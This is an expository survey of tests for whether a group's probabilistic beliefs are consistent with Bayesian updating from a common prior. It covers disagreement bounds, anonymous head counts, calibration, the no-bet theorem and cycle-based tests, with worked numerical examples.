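| People | Largest average of the widest gap | Largest probability of a gap of 0.9 or more |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.18 |
| 3 | 0.59 | 0.27 |
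| 4 | 0.67 | 0.36 |
| 5 | 0.75 | 0.45 |
| 11 | 0.90 | 1 |

To see how eleven people can always contain such a pair, suppose the office picks one person at random to receive a wrong report and another to receive proof of the state. The other nine receive correct reports. Everyone is updating correctly, because each person's reports are right nine times in ten, but one person is always certain of the truth while another gives it a probability of 0.1. An observer who picks out the most extreme pair in a large group should therefore not treat a wide gap between them as evidence against a common prior.

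### Beliefs that are independent but informative

In the earlier example with coin tosses, people learned something about the state and still held independent beliefs. This is possible because the beliefs can be negatively related within each state, which can exactly cancel the positive relation created by both depending on the state. Arieli and colleagues describe a common intuition that such beliefs can't be independent, because two beliefs that both depend on the state should also depend on each other.

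For example, suppose Ada and Ben are each at 0.9 with probability 0.9 and otherwise at 0, independently of each other, and the state is high exactly when both are at 0.9. When Ada is at 0.9, the state is high if Ben is at 0.9 too, which has probability 0.9, so her belief is correct on average. The two are 0.9 apart with probability 2 × 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.18, which is almost as often as is possible without independence. Burdzy and Pitman conjectured that two people with independent beliefs can differ by g or more, for g above 1/2, with probability at most 2g(1 − g). *A combinatorial proof of the Burdzy-Pitman conjecture* (2022) proved this.

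The most important case is the one in which both beliefs are uniform between 0 and 1. To test it, let the mediator sell to Ada when her belief is above a and buy from Ben when his is below b. Among sets of the same size, these are the most profitable. The inequality for two people becomes

(1 − a²)/2 − b²/2 ≤ (1 − a)(1 − b),

which simplifies to (a + b − 1)² ≥ 0. This is always true, so the beliefs are feasible.

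The algebra also determines the information structure. When b = 1 − a, the mediator only breaks even, so the state must be high whenever the mediator is a net seller, which is when Ada's belief is above a and Ben's is above 1 − a. Every pair of beliefs that sums to more than 1 meets this condition for some a, so the state is high for all such pairs. Similarly, the state is low whenever the sum is below 1. Gutmann and colleagues' rule is therefore the only one that works.

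Giving each person only partial information about what their uniform belief would be produces other independent beliefs. Suppose Ada learns only whether hers would be above or below 1/2, and Ben learns the same about his. Each then has a belief of 3/4 or 1/4, and their beliefs are still independent. In general, this method can produce any distribution of which the uniform distribution is a mean-preserving spread.

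For two people with the same distribution, symmetric around 1/2, nothing else is possible. Suppose the lowest fraction t of each person's beliefs averages z. By symmetry, the highest fraction t averages 1 − z. If the mediator buys from Ben in his lowest fraction and sells to Ada in her highest, the guaranteed profit is

t(1 − z) − tz − t(1 − t) = t(t − 2z).

This is positive if z is below t/2, the average of the lowest fraction t of a uniform distribution. If z is at least t/2 for every t, the uniform distribution is a mean-preserving spread of the beliefs.

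The proof depends on symmetry, and Arieli and colleagues give an example where the condition fails without it. Ada and Ben each draw a ticket that wins with probability 0.29 (exactly 1 − 1/√2), and the state is high if at least one ticket wins, so the prior is 1/2. A winner is certain of the high state, and a loser gives it a probability of 0.29, the chance that the other ticket won. These beliefs are independent and feasible. But they violate the condition because the top 29 percent of beliefs are all at 1, while the top 29 percent of a uniform distribution averages only about 0.85.

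As a group grows, independent beliefs have to become less informative. Suppose each person's belief is either r or 1 − r, equally often. When the state is high, each person is at r with probability r, so on average a share r of the group is at r. If the beliefs are independent, the number of people at r has the same distribution as the number of heads from one fair coin toss per person. The high state occurs in half of all cases, so r can't exceed the average share of heads in the half with the most heads. With many tosses, that share is only slightly above 1/2. Arieli and Babichenko calculate the exact limit on r, which is 0.75 for two or three people, 0.69 for four or five, 0.62 for ten and 0.54 for a hundred. For a large group of n people, it is about 1/2 + 1/√(2πn).

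### When beliefs are almost common knowledge

Aumann's theorem rules out any gap between posteriors that are common knowledge. In 1989, Monderer and Samet asked what happens if people are merely confident about each other's posteriors. *Common p-Belief with Plausibility Measures* (Pacuit and Yang, 2025) sets out Monderer and Samet's definitions. Here p is a level of confidence, not the prior. A person *p-believes* something if they give it a probability of at least p. A fact is *common p-belief* if some event has occurred and, whenever that event occurs, everyone p-believes both the event and the fact.

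Monderer and Samet proved that people with a common prior must have similar posteriors if those posteriors are common p-belief. Neeman refined the result in 1996, showing that the posteriors can differ by at most 1 − p. If p = 0.95, for example, they differ by at most 0.05. If p = 1, they must be equal, which is Aumann's conclusion.

The overlap argument for large gaps proves this bound too. Let C be the event that Ada's posterior x and Ben's posterior y are common p-belief. Let G now be the set of situations in which Ada p-believes C, and let H be the set in which Ben does. Ada's posterior is x throughout G, because she knows her own posterior and would otherwise give C probability zero. Likewise, Ben's posterior is y throughout H. Both sets contain C, which makes up at least a share p of each, so x and y differ by at most 1 − p.

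Ada and Ben can be as far apart as Neeman's bound allows. This can happen if each sees a report that is right nine times in ten and the two reports are never both wrong. The reports then disagree one time in five. When Ada is at 0.9 and Ben is at 0.1, each assigns probability 0.2 to this pair of posteriors, so their posteriors are common 0.2-belief. The bound then allows a gap of 0.8, which is the gap between them.

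When G and H are equally likely, Arieli and colleagues' quantitative version of Aumann's theorem directly implies Neeman's bound, because the probability of being outside H given G is at most 1 − p. Arieli and colleagues wrote, however, that they knew of no formal connection between the two results.

Pacuit and Yang extend the result to people who don't express their beliefs as probabilities. They use *plausibility measures*, which assign each event a value from an ordered scale on which some values may not be comparable. A bound like 1 − p requires subtraction, which can be defined if the scale has a form of addition. One of their two theorems also requires a form of multiplication, so that one can find the plausibility of a narrow event by multiplying the plausibility of a wider event by that of the narrow event given the wider one. The other theorem doesn't require multiplication, but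 it requires certain plausibilities to be comparable. The theorems cover, among others, *lexicographic* beliefs, which use a second probability distribution to break ties left by the first. For models of belief that don't meet the conditions, the bound typically fails or becomes trivial.

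## What do head counts, a single snapshot or known outcomes reveal?

So far the observer has needed to know who held which belief, but many polls are anonymous and record only how many people hold each belief. Suppose nine forecasters answer such a poll every year. Each starts by giving high copper demand a probability of 1/2 and ends at either 3/4 (an optimist) or 1/4. After many years, the observer knows how often there were no optimists, one optimist, and so on up to nine.

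Arieli and Babichenko prove that these counts can come from a common prior exactly when the distribution of the share of optimists is a mean-preserving spread of one in which the share is 1/4 or 3/4 with equal probability.

The two shares follow from Bayes' rule. Each forecaster's beliefs must average 1/2, so each is an optimist half the time. When a forecaster is an optimist, demand is high with probability 3/4, so both happen together with probability 1/2 × 3/4 = 3/8. Demand is high half the time, so in those years each forecaster is an optimist with probability (3/8) / (1/2) = 3/4. The average share of optimists is therefore 3/4 when demand is high and, by the same reasoning, 1/4 when it is low. The share can vary around both averages, so its distribution is a mean-preserving spread of the one that puts probability 1/2 on each average.

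For the converse, suppose the observer can divide the record into two equally likely halves, one with an average share of 3/4 and the other with an average share of 1/4. When demand is high, an office draws a count of optimists from the first half. It then picks that many forecasters at random, sends them a "high" report, and sends everyone else a "low" report. When demand is low, it does the same with the second half. Each forecaster receives a "high" report with probability 3/4 in the high state and 1/4 in the low state, so with a prior of 1/2 the reports lead to posteriors of 3/4 and 1/4. The counts match the record because the office drew them from it.

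### Nine forecasters

To find out whether such a division exists, the observer first checks that the average share over the whole record is 1/2, then ranks the polls by their number of optimists and takes the upper half. No other half has a higher average, so if the upper half averages less than 3/4, no division will work. If it averages more, the observer can swap part of it for an equal part of the lower half until its average falls to exactly 3/4. The other half then averages 1/4.

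Arieli and Babichenko apply this test to two records.

| Number of optimists among nine | Upper half of the record | Average share in the upper half | Possible with a common prior? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 9, all equally often | 5 to 9 | 7/9, or 0.778 | Yes |
| 1 to 8, all equally often | 5 to 8 | 6.5/9, or 0.722 | No |

In the first record, when demand is high, the office can draw the number of optimists from the range 5 to 9 with probability 0.95 and from the range 0 to 4 with probability 0.05. The ranges average 7 and 2, so the average number of optimists is 0.95 × 7 + 0.05 × 2 = 6.75, which is three quarters of nine.

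The second record differs only in that the forecasters are never unanimous, but this is enough to rule out a common prior. The mediator could profit by selling a copy of the good to each optimist at 3/4 and buying one from everyone else at 1/4. There are 4.5 optimists on average, so this brings in 4.5 × (3/4 − 1/4) = 2.25. With 5, 6, 7 or 8 optimists, the mediator has to supply 1, 3, 5 or 7 copies, which averages 2 over the whole record. The guaranteed profit is therefore at least 0.25.

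### Why the test does not grow with the group

Nine forecasters have 512 possible profiles if the observer knows their names, but only 10 possible head counts. Twenty forecasters have more than a million profiles and 21 head counts, and the head-count test still compares one average with 3/4. Names complicate the problem because the same information structure must make each particular person right on average. Without names, the office can choose the optimists at random, which gives everyone the same chances.

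The test gets harder if people can hold more than two beliefs. Suppose that, on average, a quarter of forecasters end at 0.2, half at 0.5 and a quarter at 0.8. The average share at each belief when demand is high is its overall share times the belief, divided by the prior. This gives shares of 0.1, 0.5 and 0.4 in the high state, and a similar calculation gives 0.4, 0.5 and 0.1 in the low state. The group as a whole must match these averages, though individual forecasters may differ from them.

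The general theorem covers any finite number of states. The record must be a mean-preserving spread of the distribution that assigns each state's prior probability to the average shares in that state. With three possible beliefs, each poll yields several shares instead of one number, so there is no "upper half" to check. The observer must divide each poll result's probability among the states, which is again a linear program.

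When the prior isn't 1/2, the high and low states don't each account for half of the polls. Suppose everyone starts at 1/3 and ends at either 0 or 1/2, like the forecaster in Liang's exercise. Nobody can be at 0 when the state is high, so everyone must be at 1/2 in at least a third of the polls. When the state is low, half the group is at 1/2 on average, but the number can vary between polls in any way that keeps this average.

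Arieli and Babichenko apply this freedom to a marketer who knows whether a product is good and sends customers private messages about it. Suppose there are ten customers, who give the product a 1/3 chance of being good and buy it if their posterior is at least 1/2. The marketer wants at least six of them to buy. If the product is good, the marketer persuades everyone. If it is bad, the marketer persuades six customers with probability 5/6 and nobody otherwise, which keeps the average at five. The marketer reaches the target with probability 1/3 + 2/3 × 5/6 = 8/9.

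### What anonymity can hide

Head counts can pass the test even when the named people's beliefs fail it. In an example from Arieli and Babichenko, half the time Ada and Ben are at 1/3 and Cleo is at 2/3, and the other half Ada and Ben are at 2/3 and Cleo is at 1/3. These beliefs can't come from a common prior, because Ada is at 1/3 exactly when Cleo is at 2/3.

An observer who sees only the counts finds one person at 2/3 half the time and two the other half. An office could produce these counts by sending a wrong report to one person, chosen at random each time, and correct reports to the other two. Each person's reports would then be right two times in three. The counts are the same whether the person who differs from the other two is always Cleo or changes each time.

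If Bayesian updating from a common prior can't explain the head counts, it can't explain the named beliefs either, because any information structure that produced the named beliefs would also produce the counts. An observer who knows who holds each belief can therefore test the head counts first, and may avoid the larger calculation.

### A single snapshot

An observer of the two geologists who put the chance of oil at 70 and 20 percent has only a snapshot. The observer knows who holds which belief, but not how often they hold these beliefs together. The observer could suppose that both started at 70 percent, that one learned nothing more, and that the other drilled a test well and found it dry. If such a well always comes up dry when there is no oil, and three times in 28 when there is, a dry well has probability 0.3 + 0.7 × 3/28 = 0.375. It then lowers the chance of oil to (0.7 × 3/28)/0.375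 = 0.2.

With two states, a true model and a common prior can produce any snapshot, for any number of people, unless one person is certain that the state is high and another is certain that it is low. To prove this, take any prior strictly between 0 and 1, and suppose that nobody is certain that the state is low. By the splitting lemma, each person could have a signal that sometimes leads to their belief in the snapshot. That belief gives the high state a positive probability, so the signal must sometimes arrive when the state is high. If people's signals are independent given the state, there is some chance that all these signals arrive together in the high state. If somebody is certain that the state is low, then nobody is certain that it is high, and the same argument works in the low state.

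With more than two states, there must be at least one state that nobody has ruled out. It isn't enough that no two people contradict each other. In the earlier example, no two people did, but Ada, Ben and Cleo had each ruled out a different one of the three states, which left none.

The chance in this proof may be tiny when the group is large, but some sharply divided large groups are not unusual. Suppose a million people start with a probability of 1/2 that demand will be high, and afterwards half of them are at 0.9 and half at 0.1. The first half might all read one newspaper, which always predicts high demand when demand will be high, but also does so one time in nine when demand will be low. The other half might read a second newspaper, which always predicts low demand when demand will be low, but also does so one time in nine when demand will be high. If the first newspaper predicts high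 demand and the second predicts low demand, their readers end up at 0.9 and 0.1. This happens one time in nine, however many readers there are.

An observer can explain some snapshots by Bayesian updating that could not occur under a feasible distribution, if people may have a false model of their signals, as Molavi's theorem allows. For example, when half of a crowd is certain of high demand and the other half is certain of low demand, the observer can suppose that they all mistook unreliable reports for proof, but no true model can produce such a crowd. Arieli and Babichenko loosely treat the two questions as equivalent in their introduction, where they write that, according to Molavi, an observer can explain every snapshot by Bayesian updating.

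### When the observer knows the outcomes

Suppose the observer has a long record of who held which belief each year and whether demand turned out to be high or low. The frequencies in this record form a joint distribution over the state and everyone's beliefs. If we treat each belief as the signal that led to it, this distribution is an information structure, so the observer doesn't have to search for one. The observer only has to check that each person is calibrated, meaning that demand was high in a share x of the years when they gave high demand a probability of x.

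Arieli and colleagues state this result in terms of how often people hold each belief in each state. Ada's beliefs fit a prior of p if, for every belief x,

(frequency of x when the state is high) / (frequency of x when the state is low) = x/(1 − x) × (1 − p)/p.

With a prior of 1/2, for example, Ada must hold the belief 3/4 three times as often when demand is high as when it is low. If every person passes this test with the same prior p, the beliefs are feasible. How people's beliefs are related within each state doesn't matter, because what Ada should conclude from a signal depends only on how often she receives it in each state, not on what Ben receives.

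This also gives another way to understand the tests for records without outcomes. In the impossible record where Ada and Ben are each at 0.9 or 0.1 and all four combinations are equally common, at least one of them must be miscalibrated, whatever the outcomes turn out to be. The observer can tell this before learning any outcomes, but can't tell which one it will be.

Calibration requires consistency, not skill. A forecaster who answers 1/2 every year is calibrated if demand is high in half of those years.

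### A crowd and a single outcome

Many surveys ask about events that happen only once, so the observer may have thousands of beliefs but just one outcome. The average belief can then differ from the prior even if everyone is a perfect Bayesian, so an observer who expects the two to be equal may wrongly conclude that the group isn't Bayesian.

Suppose everyone starts at 1/2 and receives a separate report that is right three times in four. The reports are independent given the state, and everyone knows how accurate they are. If demand is high, three quarters of the crowd end at 3/4 and the rest at 1/4, so the average is

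3/4 × 3/4 + 1/4 × 1/4 = 0.625.

If demand had been low, the average would have been 0.375. The martingale condition holds for the average over both states, but only one of them occurred.

We can find the right condition by asking how common each belief should be. Suppose the state is high, and let s(x) be the share of the crowd at belief x. In a large crowd with independent signals, this is the probability that any one person ends at x when the state is high. The overall probability of ending at x, before anyone knows the state, is P(x). By Bayes' rule,

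x P(x) = p s(x), so P(x) = p s(x)/x.

The probabilities P(x) can't add up to more than 1. Adding up the right-hand side gives p times the crowd's average of 1/x, so

the average of 1/(belief in the truth) ≤ 1/p,

where p is the prior probability of the true state. For the crowd with reports of accuracy 3/4, the average is 3/4 × 4/3 + 1/4 × 4 = 2, which is exactly 1/p. The average falls below the limit only if some signal could have ruled out the true state had it been false.

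The condition is also sufficient. When the state is high, let the office send signals that lead to each belief x with the observed frequency s(x). When it is low, let the office send the same signals with probability

s(x) × (1 − x)/x × p/(1 − p).

Bayes' rule then gives the right beliefs. If the average of 1/x is at most 1/p, these probabilities add up to at most 1, and the office can assign any remaining probability to a signal that proves the state is low.

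The crowd split evenly between 0.9 and 0.1 has an average belief of 1/2, so it passes the martingale test. But the average of 1/(belief in the truth) is 1/2 × 1/0.9 + 1/2 × 1/0.1, or about 5.6, whichever state is true. With a prior of 1/2 the limit is 2, so independent signals and a true model can't explain these beliefs. The two newspapers can explain them only because thousands of people read the same paper and make the same mistake. So an observer who uses this test needs some reason to think people's sources are separate.

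The martingale test is misleading in the other direction for the crowd in Molavi's example. A quarter of the crowd raised their belief that the state was high from 1/2 to 0.8, and the rest became certain of it. Molavi writes that these beliefs can be Bayesian only if people have a misspecified model of their signals. But if the state is high, the average of 1/(belief in the truth) is 1/4 × 1.25 + 3/4 × 1 = 1.0625, well below 2.

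A true model that fits has three signals: proof that the state is high, proof that it is low, and "probably high". In the high state, people receive proof that it is high three quarters of the time and "probably high" otherwise. In the low state, they receive "probably high" one time in sixteen and proof that it is low otherwise. Someone who receives "probably high" therefore believes the state is high with probability (1/4) / (1/4 + 1/16) = 0.8. Nobody received proof of the low state because the state was high.

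Molavi reaches a different conclusion because he sets a stricter requirement, that people expected each signal to arrive as often as it did in the one state that occurred. If the state had turned out to be low, no true model would fit, because most of the crowd had been certain it was high.

### Moving towards the truth on average

The condition also implies that a crowd's average belief in the truth, x, can't be below the prior, p. The average of 1/x is never less than 1 divided by the average of x, so if the average of x were below p, the average of 1/x would be above 1/p, which the condition rules out. The average belief can equal the prior only if everyone stays at the prior.

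In *Bayesian Inference Does Not Lead You Astray... On Average*, Francetich and Kreps (2014) proved that the average belief in the truth is at least the prior. None of the many colleagues they asked in economics and statistics already knew the result, although I. J. Good had published essentially the same theorem in 1965 and credited it to Turing.

In their example, Alice thinks there is a 0.1 chance that a die is loaded. A loaded die shows a five with probability 1/5 and each other number with probability 4/25. After one throw, her probability that the die is loaded is 2/17, or about 0.118, if she sees a five and 8/83, or about 0.096, if she doesn't. If the die is loaded, her average belief that it is loaded rises only to 0.1006, and she becomes less confident of the truth four times out of five. If many people with Alice's beliefs each threw a die loaded in this way, most of them would become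 slightly less confident that it was loaded.

Few people can move very far in the wrong direction. Francetich and Kreps show that if someone initially gives the true state probability p, the chance that they end up giving it a probability below e is at most ln(p)/ln(e). For p = 1/2 and e = 0.01, this is about 15 percent. The limit on the average of 1/x, where x is the probability a person ends up giving the true state, yields a stricter bound. For everyone below 0.01, 1/x is above 100, so if they made up more than 2 percent of the crowd, the average would exceed its limit of 2.

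This sensitivity to low beliefs can cause problems in a real survey. In a crowd of a thousand, one person who gives the true state a probability of 0.001 adds 1 to the average. A person who answers "0 percent" makes the average infinite, even if they only meant "very unlikely".

Hart and Rinott (2020) show in *Posterior Probabilities* how the whole distribution of beliefs shifts with the true state. If a state has prior probability p, a belief of q in that state is q/p times as common when the state is true as it is overall. In the crowd with reports of accuracy 3/4, for example, half of people on average across both states believe the state is high with probability 3/4, but three quarters do when it is high. The average belief in the true state is therefore p plus the overall variance of beliefs divided by p, which for this crowd is 1/2 + (1/16)/(1/2) = 0.625.

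Hart and Rinott warn that these results can fail for a statement that covers several states when the observer knows which of them is true. Suppose falling, steady and rising demand are equally likely, and people receive an encouraging signal with probability 3/8, 3/4 and 1/2 respectively. They give "demand will not fall" a probability of 10/13 if they receive the signal and 6/11 if they don't. If demand will rise, half the crowd receives the signal, and the average belief that demand will not fall is about 0.657, which is below the prior of 2/3 even though the statement is true and everyone has updated correctly.

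The observer should therefore test beliefs in the exact state that occurred. With more than two states, Arieli and colleagues require that, for each false state, the ratio of a person's belief in that state to their belief in the true state be, on average, no larger than the same ratio of the states' priors. In this example the priors are equal, so the limit is 1. When demand rises, the average ratio is exactly 1 for both falling and steady demand, so the crowd passes the test.

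## What if we know what people believe about each other's beliefs?

Suppose the observer knows what Ada and Ben believe about the state, what each believes about the other's beliefs, and so on at every level. The observer can then test for a common prior without knowing how often any of these beliefs occurs.

A type space is a compact way to write all of this down. In *Common Priors and Separation of Convex Sets*, Samet (1998) starts from a finite list of states, each describing everything anyone might learn, not just whether demand is high. The list is divided into cells separately for each person. The person learns which cell contains the true state and has one posterior for each cell, which gives that cell a probability of 1.

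For example, suppose someone draws one of four numbered balls, which may not be equally likely. Ada learns whether the number is in the lower pair or the upper pair, and Ben learns whether it is odd or even. Ada then considers her two remaining numbers equally likely, while Ben gives the smaller of his two a probability of 2/3.

| Who has learned what | Ball 1 | Ball 2 | Ball 3 | Ball 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
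| Ada: lower pair | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 | 0 |
| Ada: upper pair | 0 | 0 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Ben: odd | 2/3 | 0 | 1/3 | 0 |
| Ben: even | 0 | 2/3 | 0 | 1/3 |

Every belief about a belief follows from this table. Suppose the ball is number 1. Ada gives a probability of 1/2 to Ben's having learned "odd", in which case he gives ball 1 a probability of 2/3, and 1/2 to his having learned "even", in which case he has ruled it out. Ben gives a probability of 2/3 to Ada's having learned "lower pair", and therefore to her having these beliefs about him.

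### The priors that fit one person

The table leaves open how likely Ada thought the lower pair was before she learned anything. If she gave it a probability of a, her prior was

a × (1/2, 1/2, 0, 0) + (1 − a) × (0, 0, 1/2, 1/2).

Any a between 0 and 1 fits her beliefs, because a cancels once she learns which pair contains the ball. The priors compatible with her beliefs are therefore the convex hull of her possible posteriors. Samet points out that this holds for any type space. By the martingale condition, every prior is a weighted average of the posteriors it leads to, and because one person's cells never overlap, every weighted average of that person's posteriors is a compatible prior.

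A common prior exists when at least one prior lies in every person's convex hull. Ada's priors all make balls 1 and 2 equally likely, and balls 3 and 4 equally likely. Ben's all make ball 1 twice as likely as ball 3, and ball 2 twice as likely as ball 4. Only (1/3, 1/3, 1/6, 1/6) meets all four conditions, so it is their only common prior.

Ada and Ben may not have started from that prior. Ada's row in the table would be the same if she had started out thinking all four balls were equally likely. Hellman and Pintér (2024), in *Three Variations on Money Pump, Common Prior, and Trade*, use a similar example to argue that posteriors should come first in the theory, because people with the same posteriors will accept the same bets whatever their actual priors were.

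Now suppose Ben considers balls 2 and 4 equally likely, but still thinks ball 1 is twice as likely as ball 3. Under a common prior, ball 1 would have to be as likely as ball 2, ball 2 as likely as ball 4, and ball 4 as likely as ball 3. Ball 1 would then be as likely as ball 3, which contradicts Ben's belief, so no common prior exists.

We can picture the distributions over four balls as a solid tetrahedron with one corner for each ball. Ada's priors form a line segment inside it, and Ben's form another. The segments cross when Ben gives ball 2 a probability of 2/3, but they don't meet when he gives it 1/2.

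### A bet that pleases everyone

When the segments don't touch, Ada and Ben can find a bet that both want to make, whichever ball comes up. Suppose Ben agrees to pay Ada −6, 8, 10 or −9 if the ball is number 1, 2, 3 or 4, where a negative number means that she pays him. Their expected gains are:

- Ada, lower pair: (−6 + 8)/2 = 1
- Ada, upper pair: (10 − 9)/2 = 1/2
- Ben, odd: 2/3 × 6 − 1/3 × 10 = 2/3
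- Ben, even: (−8 + 9)/2 = 1/2

Since all four are positive, it is common knowledge that both expect to gain. By the *no-bet theorem*, a finite type space has no common prior exactly when there is a bet like this one, where the payments add up to zero in every state and every person's expected gain is positive in every state.

A common prior rules out such a bet because each person's average gain under that prior would be positive, but the gains add up to zero. Conversely, if Ada and Ben have no common prior, their sets of priors don't touch. These sets are closed, bounded and convex, so a plane can separate them strictly. This means there are payments whose expected value is above some number c under all of Ada's priors and below c under all of Ben's. Subtracting c from every payment makes Ada's expected value positive and Ben's negative. Each posterior is itself one of that person's priors,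 so this remains true whatever they learn.

In the example, payments of 1, 6, 7 and 0 have an expected value of 3.5 under every prior of Ada's and 3 under every prior of Ben's. If we subtract 3.25 from each and multiply by 4, we get −9, 11, 15 and −13. If Ben pays Ada these amounts, each of them expects to gain exactly 1, whatever they learn.

For larger groups, Samet considers lists that contain one prior for each person. If the people have no prior in common, a plane separates these lists from all lists that repeat a single prior. The plane defines a payment to each person in each state. The payments add up to less than zero in every state, but the people's expected payments add up to more than zero, whichever of their priors we choose. We can then raise some payments until the sum in each state is zero, and shift fixed amounts between people until each of them expects a gain.

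Morris first proved the theorem in a 1991 doctoral thesis, using Farkas' lemma. Feinberg proved it independently a few years later with the minmax theorem, and Samet then gave a geometric proof. In a later history of the result, Morris writes that a 1990 argument by Nau and McCardle had already implied it. Morris had considered the theorem so unimportant that the version published in 1994 is part of a lemma in an appendix.

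These authors did not all define a common prior in quite the same way. Samet allows it to give some of a person's cells a probability of zero, and Hellman shows in *Almost Common Priors* that people can then have a common prior and still openly disagree. Suppose Ada and Ben both learn whether the ball is in the lower pair. They agree on the odds within the lower pair, but in the upper pair Ada gives ball 3 a probability of 1/2 and Ben gives it 1/4. A prior that rules out the upper pair counts as common, even though they openly disagree whenever the ball comes from that pair.

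Morris requires the prior to give every cell a positive probability. The corresponding bet is easier to find, because only one person has to expect a gain in some state, as long as nobody expects a loss in any state. In Hellman's example, Ben could pay Ada 2 if the ball is number 3, and she could pay him 1 if it is number 4. If the ball is in the upper pair, Ada would expect to gain 1/2 and Ben 1/4. Otherwise, both would expect to gain nothing.

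### Comparing odds around a loop

The argument that ruled out a common prior for the balls compared two balls at a time, going from ball 1 to 2, 4, 3 and back to 1. Rodrigues-Neto (2009), in *From posteriors to priors via cycles*, turns this into a general test. Each step of a loop goes between two states that some person can't tell apart, and we write down how many times more likely that person considers the new state than the old one. A common prior exists exactly when these ratios multiply to 1 around every loop.

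| Step | Whose belief | Ratio if Ben gives ball 2 a probability of 2/3 | Ratio if he gives it 1/2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 2 | Ada | 1 | 1 |
| 2 to 4 | Ben | 1/2 | 1 |
| 4 to 3 | Ada | 1 | 1 |
| 3 to 1 | Ben | 2 | 2 |
| Product | | 1 | 2 |

Under a common prior, each ratio would equal the prior probability of the new state divided by that of the old one. Around a loop, every state's probability then appears once in a numerator and once in a denominator, so the product is 1. Conversely, if every loop has a product of 1, we can build a common prior. We give ball 1 a weight of 1 and multiply by the ratios as we move to other balls, and all routes to a ball give it the same weight. Here the weights are 1, 1, 1/2 and 1/2, and dividing by their sum gives (1/3, 1/3, 1/6, 1/6). When Ben gives ball 2 a probability of 1/2, ball 4 gets a weight of 1 through ball 2 but 1/2 through ball 3.

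The proof assumes that people give a positive probability to every state in their cells, and that one can get from any state to any other by such steps. If some states can't be reached from others, the observer can test each connected part separately.

Rodrigues-Neto also gives a shortcut for two people who could identify the state by pooling what they know. They have a common prior if what each has learned makes no difference to their beliefs about what the other has learned. In the table at the start, for example, Ada always thinks Ben is equally likely to have learned "odd" or "even", and Ben always gives "lower pair" a probability of 2/3. When people can learn many different things, there may be many loops, but Hellwig (2011), in *From Posteriors to Priors via Cycles*, proves that it is enough to check loops of four steps or fewer if every cell of each person overlaps every cell of everyone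 else. If Ada and Ben can each learn one of ten things, and each combination leaves a single state, there are 2,025 four-state loops to check.

*Constrained Mediation* (Lagziel and Lehrer, 2025) uses loops to study how a public announcement can change beliefs when the announcer knows only part of the truth. Suppose all four balls are equally likely. Ada can identify the ball unless it is 1 or 2, and Ben can identify it unless it is 3 or 4. The announcer knows only whether the number is odd or even, and wants Ada, when unsure, to give ball 1 a probability of 1/3 and Ben, when unsure, to give ball 3 a probability of 2/3. A common prior of (1/6, 1/3, 1/3, 1/6) would fit both beliefs, but this announcer can't produce them. The announcer can't tell ball 1 from ball 3, or ball 2 from ball 4, so any announcement that moves Ada to 1/3 for ball 1 would also move Ben to 1/3 for ball 3. Lagziel and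 Lehrer detect such failures by adding steps between states that the announcer can't tell apart.

### Expectations of expectations

*Common Priors and Markov Chains* (Samet, 1996) gives another test, which uses only expected values. For any quantity that depends on the state, we can work out Ada's expectation of it, then Ben's expectation of her expectation, then her expectation of his, and so on. Samet proves that every such sequence converges to a number that is common knowledge, as long as each person keeps appearing in it. A common prior exists exactly when, for every quantity, all orders of the people lead to the same number. This result requires the same two assumptions as the loop test.

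Let the quantity be 1 if the ball is number 1 and 0 otherwise. Ada's expectation is 1/2 for the lower pair and 0 for the upper pair. If Ben gives ball 2 a probability of 2/3, he always gives the lower pair a probability of 2/3, so his expectation of Ada's expectation is always 1/3. Ben's own expectation is 2/3 for odd numbers and 0 for even ones, and Ada's expectation of his expectation is also always 1/3. Both results equal the common prior's probability for ball 1.

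If Ben instead gives ball 2 a probability of 1/2, his expectation of Ada's expectation is 1/3 if the number is odd and 1/4 if it is even. Ada considers odd and even equally likely, so her expectation of his expectation is 7/24, and further steps don't change it. But if the sequence starts with Ben's expectation, it still ends at 1/3. The two limits differ, so Ada and Ben have no common prior.

These sequences converge because each expectation is an average of the previous values, which brings the highest and lowest values closer together. Under a common prior, averaging a quantity within a person's cells doesn't change its overall average, so every sequence converges to that average.

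For the converse, suppose that for each quantity, all orders lead to the same number. As with ball 1, we can find this number for each state and use it as the state's probability. These probabilities form a distribution, and the expected value it gives any quantity is the number that quantity's sequences lead to. A sequence that begins with Ada's expectation of a quantity leads to the same number as the quantity's other sequences, so the distribution gives the quantity and her expectation of it the same average. This makes the distribution one of her priors. The same argument applies to everyone else, so it is a common prior.

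Expected values are enough for Samet's test, even though they contain much less information than distributions of belief. Golub and Morris (2017), in *Higher-Order Expectations*, explain that this is because the test covers every quantity the observer can define, including those that depend on what several people have learned. Suppose Ada, Ben and Cleo each toss a coin in private, and each thinks the others' coins are fair and unrelated to their own. But Ada thinks that Ben's and Cleo's coins match with probability 0.9. If the observer asks only about Ben's coin, every sequence ends at 0.5. If the observer asks whether Ben's and Cleo's coins match, a sequence that starts with Ada ends at 0.9 and one that starts with Ben ends at 0.5.

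Golub and Morris therefore study a weaker test, which starts only from quantities that depend on some external state, such as demand. People pass it exactly when each has some prior such that all their priors give the same averages for these quantities and for everyone's expectations built on them. Two people can fail this test. If the external state is the number on the ball, the limits of 7/24 and 1/3 differ, so the claim in Golub and Morris's introduction that two people always pass can't be right. Two people do always pass a still weaker test in the same paper, which lets the limit depend on who forms the first expectation.

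### How rare and how far away

With Ada's beliefs as in the table, the balls can have a common prior only if Ben gives ball 1, when the number is odd, exactly the same probability as he gives ball 2 when the number is even. If he gave them 2/3 and 0.66, there would be no common prior. In the first chapter of Hellman's *Common Priors and Uncommon Priors* (2012), Hellman and Samet study how typical this is by holding fixed what each person can learn and varying the probabilities.

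If the cells are *tight*, every set of beliefs has a common prior. When all the states are connected, tight means that telling anyone anything more would split the states into separate parts, and so create new common knowledge. If the cells are not tight, the sets of beliefs that have a common prior are *nowhere dense*, meaning that arbitrarily close to any set of beliefs there is a whole region of beliefs without one.

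Counting connected cells shows whether they are tight. With n people and m states, there can be at most (n − 1)m + 1 cells in total, and the cells are tight exactly when there are that many. For two people and four balls the limit is five, but Ada and Ben have two cells each, so their four cells are not tight. If Ben also learned the ball's number whenever it was odd, he would have three cells, which would bring the total to five and break the loop from ball 1 to 2, 4, 3 and back. Any probabilities would then fit some common prior. If he still considered balls 2 and 4 equally likely, for example, the prior would make all four balls equally likely.

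In many economic models, every combination of the players' types is a separate state. Hellman and Samet show that with at least two people and two states, the cells in these models are never tight, so almost any change to the probabilities destroys the common prior.

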